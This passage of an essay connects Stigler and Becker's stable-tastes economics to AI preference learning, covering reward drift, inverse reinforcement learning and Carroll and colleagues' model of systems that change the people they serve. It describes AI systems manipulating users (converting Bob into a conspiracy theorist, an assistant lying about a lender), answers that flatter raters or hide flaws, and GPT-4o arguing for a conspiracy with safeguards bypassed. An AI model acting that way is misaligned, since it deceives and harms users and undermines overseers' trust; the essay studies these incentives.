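A two-point cut is about a quarter of the average offered rate of 7.9 percent a month. The photograph had a clear effect only on men. The one feature that compared prices had no detectable effect. Bertrand and colleagues warn that they tested many features and failed to predict which would work. The experiment was also too small to detect effects much smaller than that of a two-point rate cut, so those it did detect may be overestimates.

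The photograph could have worked by changing beliefs, if clients took it to mean they would meet an attractive loan officer. Bertrand and colleagues cannot rule this out with their design, but they think it unlikely because the clients had borrowed from the lender before and most had visited a branch within about a year. They also doubt that the ads made the loans more enjoyable, since people mostly borrowed to pay for necessities.

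The effect of the number of example loans is harder to explain by information, because the longer table contained everything in the shorter one. An economist could say that reading the extra examples takes effort, which raises the shadow price of applying. If the longer table discouraged everyone equally, reading three more examples would have to deter each client as much as an extra 2.3 points of monthly interest. On a typical four-month loan of 1,000 rand, that interest comes to 92 rand, more than half a day's income for a typical borrower.

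The responses to price also fit Stigler and Becker's simplest formula badly. The total amount borrowed had a price elasticity of only 0.34, and when demand is that inelastic, the formula predicts that an ad that raises g will reduce borrowing. But this is an imperfect test, because the formula describes how much of a product people use, while the successful ad features mainly affected whether people borrowed at all.

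Dividing the photograph's effect by the effect of the interest rate does not show that the photograph worked through price or information, because a researcher can do the same division for anything that affects applications, such as a thunderstorm that keeps people at home. The longer deadline had the same effect as a rate cut of about 10 percentage points, but the average rate was 7.9 percent, so a cut that large would mean paying people to borrow. The virtual price in the tobacco study is a similar conversion.

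The price equivalent helps a lender decide whether to print a photograph or lower its rate, because the lender needs to know only how many people will apply. It is a poor measure of what clients gain. A client who borrows 1,000 rand for four months because of a two-point rate cut pays 80 rand less in interest than one who borrows at the full rate because of the photograph.

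## Do AI preference learners follow the same rule?

Engineers who train an AI system on people's choices have to decide what to do when those choices change. For example, a chatbot user may often see two answers to her question, one long and one short, and pick the one she thinks is better. In January she is new to programming and picks the long answer in 90 of 100 comparisons. By June she programs well and picks the long answer in only 2 of 20.

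The engineers could fit one fixed reward function to all 120 picks and treat whatever it doesn't explain as noise. They could also fit a fixed reward function that accounts for her experience, so that long answers are worth more to a beginner. Or they could let the reward function change over time and count recent picks more heavily, say by giving each month half the weight of the month after it. In July she asks a question about programming and another about tax law, which is new to her.

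| How the engineers treat the change | Chance that she picks the long answer on programming | Chance that she picks the long answer on tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, change treated as noise | 77% | 77% |
| Fixed reward that depends on her experience | 10% | 90% |
| Reward that drifts over time | 21% | 21% |

Only the engineers who bring in her experience follow the stable-tastes rule, because they explain the change by something other than taste. Those who treat the change as noise, as most preference learners do, also assume fixed tastes, but they drop the search for causes, which was Stigler and Becker's reason for making the assumption. Engineers who let the reward change over time give up fixed tastes, and they usually don't look for causes either.

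The right prediction about tax law depends on why she changed. If she has grown impatient with long answers, 21 percent will be closer than 90. Her picks so far can't show why she changed, because they were all about programming and her experience grew as the months passed.

### Averaging the change away

The usual formula for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

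Here r is the reward function, and the formula contains no date. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers fit r. For each comparison, they calculate the probability that r's scores gave to the answer the person picked. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, and the engineers look for the scores that minimize the total loss.

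Suppose the user made ten comparisons in each month and picked the long answer nine times in January and once in June. A single model fitted to both months would set the gap between the two scores to zero and predict that she would pick each answer half the time, although she was not indifferent in either month. Fitting each month separately would give a gap of 2.2 in January and −2.2 in June.

The single gap fits badly, with an average loss of 0.69 per comparison against 0.33 for the two separate gaps. But the loss would also be 0.69 for someone who picked at random. Engineers who look only at the average loss cannot tell a person who changed her mind from one who never had a view. They would have to check whether the errors depend on the date.

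Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, writing that changes in preference over time "appear as label noise". The problem also affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, because this method uses the same formula.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which works from actions instead of comparisons, also leaves out the date, but it can explain a good deal by circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on the estimates were 16 to 24 percent better on a global measure of quality. A driver who leaves the highway when traffic builds up fits such a model without a change in her reward function, because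 the data include the traffic. If she avoids highways after an accident that is not in the data, the model can explain the change only as noise.

Whether the method follows the stable-tastes rule depends partly on what the engineers record. In economists' versions of these models, choices look random because the person knows things that the observer does not. The noise then represents circumstances, as Stigler and Becker would want, but the modeler doesn't have to identify them. This noise is also poorly suited to representing a lasting change, because the standard models treat the unobserved influences on one choice as unrelated to those on the next. A driver who avoids highways every day for a year, for example, is plainly responding to something that persists.

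### Treating a changing person as a learner

A few researchers have built preference learners that explain changes in a person's choices by changes in what she knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of a robot helping someone arrange her desk. She tries one arrangement after another to see what works, so a robot that takes each attempt as a sign of what she likes will draw the wrong conclusion.

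A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In Chan and colleagues' version, a person asks for one of the options, and a robot carries out that option or a different one. The person finds out how good the result was, but the robot sees only what she asks for. Chan and colleagues introduce the problem by noting that preferences change with experience. In their model, however, she learns more about the options while how much she would enjoy each one stays fixed, so the model follows the stable-tastes rule.

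If a person already knew what she liked and only made occasional mistakes, a robot helping her could choose whatever she asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from this policy stays below a fixed limit, however long the two work together. They also prove that the policy can fail forever if she is still learning what she likes.

Suppose she can spend each evening at a familiar kind of concert, which is always worth 0.5 to her, or at the opera, which is worth 1 on 70 percent of evenings and nothing on the rest. She always asks for whichever has been better on average so far. If her first opera is bad (a 30 percent chance), her average for opera is zero and she never asks for it again. A robot that takes her requests at face value will book the familiar concert every time from then on, and she will get 0.2 less per evening on average than she would at the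 opera.

A robot designed for a learner would book more operas before relying on her requests. After 20 operas, the chance that her average is still no better than the familiar concert falls below 5 percent. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the best policies for helping a learner generally explored on her behalf, observed her requests, and then settled on the best option. The policies for helping someone who already knew her tastes did not explore first.

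They also found that people who learn better on their own are not always easier to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on one choice if left alone. But the robot can tell from her requests exactly how each choice turned out. When every result is either good or bad, she and the robot together can do as well as the best possible learner.

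All this assumes that she is discovering how much she enjoys opera. If the 20 operas instead gave her a taste for it, she might make the same requests, and the robot would have helped create the preference it was meant to learn.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, used a similar idea to study how doctors chose a patient from the waiting list each time a liver became available for transplant. Using American records of patients who registered between 1995 and 2020, they described each possible match by eight features, such as the patient's age and several blood tests, and estimated how much weight each feature carried in the decisions at different dates. They attributed changes in these weights to changes in what doctors believed about transplants, not in what doctors wanted from them.

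In 2000, two of the blood tests, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), mattered least. Both became much more important after 2002, when MELD, a new score for the severity of liver disease, weighted them heavily. Their importance fell toward the end of the decade, as more patients received priority as exceptions to the score, and rose again after 2015, when a cap on these exceptions took effect. The researchers had not given the program any information about these events.

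This is good evidence that the method detects real changes in behavior, but weaker evidence that doctors' knowledge changed. Some doctors may have learned from the new score that INR matters, while others may just have followed the official guidance. Stigler and Becker could accept either explanation, since neither involves taste. But a hospital that wanted to find out whether its doctors agreed with the guidance would need to know which explanation was true.

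For the liver records, Hüyük and colleagues also used a version of their method that does not estimate a fixed reward and assumes only that the weights on the features move smoothly over time. They call these weights beliefs, but if we call them tastes, the same equations describe doctors whose tastes drift. A more restrictive version has a fixed set of true weights, and the doctors' beliefs about them must change as a rational person's would in response to evidence. A doctor who grew less certain as evidence accumulated would not fit this version, so here "learning" means more than a change in weights. Hüyük and colleagues write that they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions with their method.

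Later work has made this kind of inference more efficient. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, estimate one reward function from a small number of recordings made while an agent is still learning its task. *IBCB* (2024) describes a method that learns from the whole history of an expert's changing behavior, including the early, less expert part.

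### Letting the reward drift

Other researchers let the reward function itself change. Much of this work began with animals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) recounts how Ashwood and colleagues proposed dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in 2022, on the grounds that tiredness, a full stomach or curiosity can change an animal's goals. Their method describes the reward as a mixture of a few fixed maps, each of which says how attractive every place is for one purpose. With two maps, a mouse's reward for being in place s at time t might be

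r(s, t) = w₁(t) × water(s) + w₂(t) × shelter(s).

The maps stay the same while the weights w₁ and w₂ change smoothly. The 2023 paper added a version in which the animal switches abruptly from one goal to another. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards that vary over time and applies its wider method to freely moving mice.

Becker would probably have said that the mouse's tastes are fixed and its thirst varies. If thirst is an argument of the function, the formula above is an extended utility function. The two accounts differ only if someone ties the weights to something measurable. If the weight on water depends on the hours since the mouse last drank, we can predict what it will do after a day without water. A model whose weights may follow any smooth path will fit the mouse's past behavior at least as well, but it can't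 make that prediction.

Son and colleagues applied drift to chatbots. They added a date to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of a pick depends on the rewards at the time:

chance of picking A over B at time t = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))).

To estimate the present reward, they multiply the loss on each past comparison by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The 21 percent prediction for the chatbot user came from this kind of weighting, with a γ of one half per month. The method does not specify how the reward changes, and its proof requires only a known limit on how much the reward can change in total.

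Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, an open-weight language model. They spread comparisons over 100 dates, labeling the early ones with one automatic scoring program and the rest with another. When the switch came late and affected most of the labels, ordinary training learned the old preferences, and the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In another test, the labels shifted gradually from survey answers in the United States to answers in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted over 60 percent of the final preferences correctly, against about 55 percent for ordinary training. With little or no drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to the model's prompt made hardly any difference.

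The early and late labels in these experiments came from different programs or different countries, so nobody changed their mind. The tests therefore show that the method can follow a change in the labels, whatever the cause. Son and colleagues also define preference drift broadly. The causes they list include new information, a change in who is answering the questions, and social influence. An economist would not call the first two a change in taste. The method deals with all of them by forgetting old data, which improves the new estimates but does not explain why the labels changed.

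*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) discounts old evidence in a slightly different way, by keeping the adjustments to its estimate the same size. Most learning programs make smaller adjustments as evidence accumulates, on the assumption that the answer is fixed. Keeping them the same size lets the estimate follow a reward that jumps at unknown times, but the estimate never settles completely, even if the reward stops changing.

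*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that allowing the reward to change also makes it harder to identify. Even a perfect diary left two of the pianist's four rewards free to take any value. If her rewards may differ every week, two are free each week, or 104 in a year. The paper reduces this freedom partly by favoring the explanation in which the reward switches the fewest times.

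A preference for few switches is also a tie-breaking convention. Like Stigler and Becker's rule, it starts from the presumption that tastes are stable, but evidence can override that presumption. If no fixed reward function fits the record, the program reports a switch and the time it happened. Someone can then look for what else changed at that time.

### A chatbot that keeps notes

Engineers face a similar choice when they build a chatbot that keeps written notes about each user. Suppose the chatbot noted in January that the programmer likes long explanations, and in June she asks for a short one. It could keep the note and treat her request as an exception, replace the note with a preference for short explanations, or write that she likes long explanations of subjects that are new to her. If she asked for a short explanation because she had gained experience, only the last note would help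 with her question about tax law, but that note would mislead the chatbot if she had just become impatient.

Written notes handle this better than a reward function because they can include a reason, and the chatbot can ask the user whether that reason is right. This works only if the chatbot keeps the old note and its date. A chatbot that overwrites its notes will have a current description of her, but no record that anyone could use to work out why she changed.

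### What AI researchers say about Stigler and Becker

Carroll and colleagues discuss the 1977 paper and accept that a theory of changing preferences may add needless complexity, which is one reason economists have avoided such theories. But they reject the assumption of fixed preferences for AI systems that deal with people because, in their words, "influence effects are too important to be ignored". An AI system may cause the preference changes it is learning about, and its designers have to decide whether to reward it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues do not object that Stigler and Becker explained behavior badly.

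But their view of what counts as a change in preferences is closer to the economists' than this suggests. Someone who wants breakfast at eight and doesn't want it at nine, having eaten, may not have changed her preferences in any useful sense. Carroll and colleagues also think we generally shouldn't describe a change in beliefs about the world as a change in the reward function.

Current methods can't separate a person's preferences from her mood, mistakes and beliefs, all of which affect her choices. Carroll and colleagues informally define her reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if someone ran it on her now. That function therefore combines all four, and what counts as a change in it depends on the state of technology. If engineers learn to measure beliefs separately, they will classify some of what they now call changing rewards as changing beliefs.

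Carroll and colleagues also consider whether Becker's later approach would solve the problem, although they do not attribute it to him. Engineers could include the person's state of mind in the description of the world and use one reward function that depends on it, which would stay the same even when the person changed. Carroll and colleagues prove that something like this is always possible once someone has decided how to score a whole history of events. The engineers record everything that has happened so far, give no reward until the end, and then give the score as the reward.

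This is the extended utility function in machine learning terms, and it has the same limitation. A fixed reward function over histories could score the music listener's change by her old taste or her new one, and the mathematics does not determine which to use.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw the boundary differently. They define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. They count skill among the causes of preference change because people on average prefer activities they find easier. Stigler and Becker would describe the same fact as a fall in the activity's shadow price. Both groups would expect people to listen to more music if a music app trained their ears. Franklin and colleagues would add that the app had changed its users' preferences, and would ask whether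 users approve of how it did so, a question that does not arise if tastes are assumed to be stable.

### The case for a fixed reward

Engineers have good practical reasons to start with a fixed reward function, since it gives them one target to train toward and lets them combine data from different dates. In the chatbot example, the version with drift gave each January pick about 3 percent of the weight of a June pick, so the 120 comparisons carried little more information than the 20 from June. If the user's tastes had not changed, the engineers would have wasted most of their data about her.

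Son and colleagues prove that, when the reward may drift, an upper limit on their method's expected loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The usual limit for a fixed reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Engineers therefore need 16 times as much data to halve the limit if the reward may drift, compared with four times as much if it is fixed. Actual losses may be much smaller than these limits. Drift may not account for the whole difference, since Son and colleagues cite a limit of n^(−1/4) for fixed rewards when the labels contain errors.

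Hüyük and colleagues show the drawback more directly with simulations. They combined real transplant data with simulated decision-makers, so they knew the true beliefs at every date and could measure each method's error. For a decision-maker whose knowledge improved steadily, the average errors were as follows.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Assume that all eight features matter equally | 0.238 |
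| One fixed reward for the whole record | 0.165 |
| A separate reward for each fifth of the record | 0.289 |
| A separate reward for each tenth of the record | 0.386 |
| A separate reward for every decision | 1.103 |
| Fixed reward, with beliefs that respond to evidence | 0.153 |
| Beliefs that change smoothly over time | 0.134 |

The fixed reward was wrong by construction, because this decision-maker's behavior did change. It still did much better than estimating a new reward for each period, and this held for all seven kinds of decision-maker the researchers simulated. Dividing the record into five parts was worse than assuming that every feature matters equally. The separate estimates failed because each relied on less data and ignored what had happened just before and after. The two best methods allowed for change but linked each date to its neighbors. An engineer who can't use such a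 method may be better off with the fixed reward, even if she doesn't believe the reward is fixed.

Stigler and Becker's own argument also supports a fixed reward function. If engineers can blame every failed prediction on drifting tastes, they will never discover that they left something out of the model. A team whose chatbot predicts users' choices badly might conclude that users are fickle, when in fact beginners and experts want different answers. If the reward function is fixed, the team can still see that the model fits poorly.

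But this helps only if engineers look at the failure. Economists who follow the stable-tastes rule treat an unexplained change as something they still have to explain. In ordinary reward modeling, it becomes part of the noise, and the engineers may never examine it. They could follow the rule more closely with little extra work by recording the date of each comparison and checking whether the errors cluster in time. If the errors do cluster, the engineers can look for a circumstance that changed, and attribute the errors to drift if they find none.

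Even then, they may not be able to tell a new preference from a new belief. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 a lack of research separating changes in people's rewards from changes in their beliefs about those rewards. For the chatbot user, the engineers could at least test whether experience was the cause by having her compare a few answers about tax law. If she picks the long answers again, experience was probably the cause. If she keeps picking the short ones, the engineers will have to look for another reason, which may be her taste.

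## What a fixed reward function hides about manipulation

An engineer who misreads why a user's ratings changed will predict his next ratings badly. The problem is more serious if the system she is training can influence his ratings, because it may then score well by changing the user instead of serving him. Carroll and colleagues modeled this second problem formally.

The Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step the system takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new situation, and the same reward function sets the reward at every step. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the state of mind of the person who rates the system's actions. This includes anything that affects his ratings, such as his preferences, beliefs and mood. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can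 move the person from one state of mind to another.

In symbols, the chance that the next step brings situation s′ and state of mind θ′ is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s and θ are the present situation and state of mind and a is the system's action. The reward is R(s, a, s′; θ). Any state of mind can supply this score, including one that the person is not in at the time. The model can therefore record what someone thinks today of a thing he would enjoy only after he had changed.

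### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original state of mind. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | Showing him conspiracy theories | Leaving him alone |
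|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system deals with Bob for three steps, and its designers score each step by his state of mind when the system acts. Showing him the theories every time scores −100 on the first step, while he still dislikes them, and 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100. Leaving him alone scores 10 each time, for a total of 30. The highest-scoring plan is to convert him, although nobody asked for that and he didn't want it.

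| Whose view sets the scores | Theories at all three steps | Left alone at all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 100 | 30 |
| The original Bob's | −300 | 30 |
| The conspiracy theorist's | 300 | −300 |

The original Bob objects to all three showings, including the two he would enjoy, while the conspiracy theorist would object just as strongly to being left alone. No plan is best by both standards, so Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous".

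An objective creates an influence incentive when every best-scoring plan makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The change counts even if it is an unintended side effect. In Bob's case, conversion scores 100n − 200 over n steps and restraint scores 10n, so restraint scores higher over one or two steps and the incentive appears at three. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for irreversible changes in settings without chance. If the person's average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the best plan will include the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

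Engineers could make the system plan only one step ahead, but some kinds of influence raise its reward immediately. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes users' trust in the site later, and YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. A system may also plan further ahead than it seems to. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, its choices can approach those of a system that plans the entire session.

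### The conversion as an investment

An economist can describe all this without any change of taste by following Becker and including Bob's past among the arguments of one extended utility function. Let S be his stock of consumption capital, which is 0 for the original Bob and 1 once he has absorbed the theories. She keeps the four scores from the first table and relabels the rows "S = 0" and "S = 1", so the function, and therefore Bob's taste, stays the same when S changes.

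The conversion becomes an investment. The first showing gives Bob −100 instead of 10, a loss of 110. Each later showing gives him 100 instead of the 10 he would have had without the capital, a gain of 90. After two later showings, his total is 100 instead of 30, a net gain of 70. Like the music listener, Bob has a "beneficial" addiction in Stigler and Becker's sense, although he would be miserable if the supply stopped.

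On this account, Bob would have chosen the conversion himself if he had looked ahead. But the original Bob scores the whole plan at −300. The extended utility function gives the second showing a single score of 100. The dynamic-reward model gives it two scores, 100 from the conspiracy theorist and −100 from the original Bob. The fixed function omits the −100, which represents Bob's objection to becoming someone who enjoys this material.

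The economist might answer that Bob's objection is a bad forecast, like a child's certainty that he will always hate the piano. We could check this by telling Bob, accurately, how much he would come to enjoy the theories. If he then agrees to watch them, his objection was a bad forecast. If he still refuses, the four scores don't describe what he wants.

She could repair the function by adding a loss of 200 for becoming a conspiracy theorist. The conversion would then total −100, less than the 30 for leaving him alone, and the function would again be fixed. But before adding the loss, she has to decide that the refusal counts. She could just as well have asked the conspiracy theorist, who is glad he was converted, and added a bonus.

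Becker himself analyzed a case in which one person shapes another's preferences for gain. In his *Nobel Lecture*, he described parents who worry about their old age and try to instill guilt, duty and love in their children so that the children will support them. He wrote of "manipulating" the children's experiences (the quotation marks are his) and treated the effort as an investment that parents compare with other ways of saving.

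Suppose a daughter values each dollar at one unit. Her upbringing makes her feel 8 units of guilt if she gives her parents nothing and 2 units if she gives them $5. She gives the $5, because losing 7 units (5 in money and 2 in guilt) is better than losing 8. Her parents gain $5, and she is 7 units worse off than if she had never learned to feel guilty. Selfish parents would instill this guilt if doing so cost them less than $5. Parents who valued her dollars as much as their own would not, because her loss exceeds their gain. Becker showed that parents who care about their children and plan to leave them money value their children's dollars this way, so they never gain by making the children feel guiltier.

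In this case the fixed function shows the harm, because guilt lowers the daughter's utility. It shows no harm in Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob scores higher than before. The same would be true of the daughter if her parents had instilled love instead of guilt. If giving them the $5 pleased her by 6 units, she would gain 1 and they would gain 5, whether they had simply raised an affectionate child or had set out to secure an income.

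### A fixed reward for any objective

The economist can always repair Bob's function in this way. Carroll and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that engineers can turn any rule for scoring whole histories into one fixed reward function that favors the same plans, by giving the score as the reward at the end of the history.

One fixed reward function for Bob assigns 100 to the history "theories, theories, theories" and 30 to "alone, alone, alone". Another assigns −300 and 30 to the same histories. Only a system trained on the first function would convert him. Both functions are stable, so we can't tell from a reward function's stability whether it rewards manipulation.

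The rule that leads to Bob's conversion scores each step by the person's current state of mind. It looks like the natural choice because it is simpler to implement than most rules, since engineers only have to include the person's present state of mind in the description of the situation, not their whole history.

That rule can even favor a plan that scores worse than leaving the person alone by the standards of every state of mind. Suppose someone's first state of mind gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and her second gives 25 and 20, so in either state she prefers to be left alone. Influence leads to the second state, and leaving her alone leads back to the first. Starting in the first state, the best three-step plan under the rule is to influence her twice and then leave her alone, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving her alone throughout earns 15. But by the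 first state's scores, this plan earns 5 and leaving her alone throughout earns 15. By the second's, they earn 65 and 75.

Her higher scores in the second state would be a good reason for the plan if she rated both states on the same scale. She would then really be happier, as a patient may be after a treatment he disliked. But she may only have become a more generous rater, which would produce the same scores. An economist who puts both states into one utility function assumes a common scale, as in the case of the listener whose skill rose.

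The common scale causes trouble with Bob too. Even if he truly minded the conversion, scoring the first showing lower than −100 might not prevent it. At −200, the conversion would total 0 and the system would not convert him. But the conspiracy theorist he would become could then raise his own score from 100 to 150, which would bring the total back to 100. If Bob can set his scores to get his way both before and after the conversion, the scores never settle.

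### Diana and the personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same structure. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge leaves her energized, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. When energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

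Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the trainer's actions change her state of mind exactly as the other system's actions change his. Many people would still want the trainer to get Diana off the couch and the other system to leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only the scores and the way actions change states of mind must recommend influence for both or for neither, so if these people are right, it will give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

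Carroll and colleagues are not sure that the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have good reason to want some peace. But their argument requires only that some pair of cases has the same numbers and different right answers, and such pairs are easy to imagine.

A more serious objection is that the two descriptions leave out what matters. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer for this purpose, while Bob signed up to watch the news. Engineers could add such facts to the model, and a rule could then treat the two cases differently. But they would first have to decide which facts matter, and they can't work that out from the scores. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts for a system as open-ended as a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

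### Eight rules and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for scoring a system when the person may change. The third column below applies when the system starts with the original Bob or the tired Diana and has at least three steps, except under the myopic rule, where it looks only one step ahead.

| Rule | Whose view sets the scores | What the system does to Bob and Diana | Main weakness |
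|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Influences both | Favors moving people into states of mind that give high scores |
| Final | The person's at the end | Influences both | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves both alone | Can lock people into the views they started with |
| Natural shifts | The views the person would have had without the system | Leaves both alone | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone |
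| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves both alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for one step | Leaves both alone | Misses later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | The designers may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Leaves both alone | One objecting state of mind can block help |

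Current training methods resemble several of these rules, though the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come close to the real-time rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final rule if we assume that a rater forms her opinion while reading an answer and judges it at the end. An answer can then score well by flattering her or hiding a flaw.

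The initial rule can reinforce harmful views, though it looks safest because a system that serves the views someone started with seems to have no reason to change them. In one of two examples Carroll and colleagues give against the rule, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial views will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Retraining it later may not help, because by then he may ask for the same encouragement.

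The other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about Derek, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores it −10 per step. So the initial rule can lead a system to change a person's views after all, and then to ignore the views he ends up with. The natural-shifts rule leads to the same mistake, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

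*ParetoUD*, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal. A plan passes only if the person would score it at least as high as inaction from every state of mind they could reach. The system then picks a passing plan that no other passing plan can beat in one state of mind without scoring lower in another. The rule never compares scores between states of mind, so it isn't distorted by a state in which the person scores everything highly. It can still allow the system to help. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, and so does Taylor now, so the system may encourage either career.

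The philosophical debate about nudges has produced similar tests. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterward. Bob's conversion passes that test but fails Pettigrew's stricter one, which requires people to approve both before and after. The nudge to Diana also fails the stricter test, which is the drawback of its caution. Under ParetoUD, even a state of mind that the person never enters can rule out a plan. The original Bob might like a course on checking sources, but the system could not offer it if the conspiracy theorist he might have become would hate it.

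Rules that compare a plan with inaction also need a definition of inaction. Inaction is fairly clear for a trainer who can keep quiet, but a news feed has to show its stories in some order. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and aims to govern it responsibly instead of promising neutrality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even a personalized assistant treats preferences as a fixed target if it aims at the user's current ones.

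### What the stable-tastes account catches

An economist who follows the stable-tastes rule can distinguish Bob from Diana even though their scores are the same. She would search for causes, as Stigler and Becker recommended, by asking what else changed besides the scores. She would find that Bob now believes things that are false, while Diana has only gotten some exercise.

Suppose one of the theories is that the tap water is poisoned, and Bob starts to spend $10 a week on bottled water. He thinks it is worth $15 a week to his health, so he feels $5 a week better off. But it does nothing for his health, so he is $10 a week worse off. As with the false ad for the tonic, we can work out his loss without choosing between the old Bob and the new one, as long as we value the water by its actual effects.

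Carroll and colleagues also think it is important to model beliefs separately, but they add that this doesn't remove the need to choose an objective. If the objective uses the beliefs Bob holds, a system can still earn reward by misleading him. They suggest evaluating each step as he would if his beliefs were correct, which requires someone to know which beliefs are correct.

The stable-tastes account also reveals harm that takes the form of depleted capital. Suppose an app's videos become less enjoyable the more of them a user has seen. Like the heroin user, she may watch more while enjoying it less. Engineers who train the app on viewing time will record the increase as an improvement, and if they think her taste for the videos has grown, they will see no reason to doubt that conclusion. An economist who holds her taste fixed has to find another explanation for the increase, and may discover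 that she now gets less enjoyment from each hour.

But some manipulation involves neither a false belief nor depleted capital. In a variation of Bob's example, the system shows him genuine clips of people being humiliated. He forms no false beliefs about them or about how often this happens. He keeps his friends, his health and his other pleasures, but he learns to relish cruelty, and his scores follow the same pattern as before. Under a fixed function that scores each step by his current capital, this looks like an investment that paid off, and his earlier disgust looks like the dull first month of piano lessons.

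Manipulation can also depend on the method of influence. Suppose one system persuades a man to take up hunting by answering his questions, and another does it by sending him hunting videos late at night, when he is too tired to think about them. He may end up with the same beliefs, skills and pleasures either way. If manipulation means influence that bypasses a person's judgment, only the second system manipulates him. A reward function over results would in that case give both systems the same score. A reward function over full histories could penalize the late-night videos, as Theorem 2 allows, but its designers would have to identify the objectionable methods themselves.

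### When "her tastes changed" is the wrong description

Designers can also make the opposite mistake of attributing too much to changes of taste. As long as learning methods can't separate preferences from beliefs, the reward function inferred for a user may change when she only learns a fact, so a rule against changing people's reward functions will also restrict teaching.

The programmer preferred long answers as a beginner and short ones as an expert. If the chatbot taught her to program, it changed how she rates its answers, and she would not have changed in the same way without it. The constrained real-time rule would have required the chatbot to leave her a beginner. It seems better to say, with Stigler and Becker, that she acquired a skill.

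*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction between changes in moral preferences. It argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes and may ignore others, and that the reasons for a change help to decide whether it is legitimate. A change is more legitimate when the person has thought through all the information in front of her than when she has stopped paying attention. An engineer who sees only that the ratings changed can't tell these two cases apart.

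Attributing a user's behavior to a change in taste can also hide a lie. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a user that her usual lender has stopped offering loans, so she borrows from another that charges $80 more. She keeps using the new lender and rates the assistant's suggestions highly. If the assistant's designers record a new preference, they may think that respecting her autonomy means going along with it. An economist who assumed her tastes hadn't changed would look for a change in prices or information and would probably find the lie. The designers could also tell her the truth and see whether she goes back to her old lender.

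## What AI systems have been found to change in people

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, with its safeguards bypassed, argued for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second copy of it rebutted each false claim the first had made. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

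An economist who treats tastes as fixed would expect this, since correcting the information reversed the effect. But the effect was measured by how strongly people believed the theory, which would not show whether the conversation had also given someone a taste for secret knowledge.

Other studies measure what people support, how much they use a product, or how much they enjoy it and want more. All of these depend on beliefs, prices and habits as well as taste, so what researchers can conclude about taste depends on what else they measured or held fixed.

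### Persuasion by volume of claims

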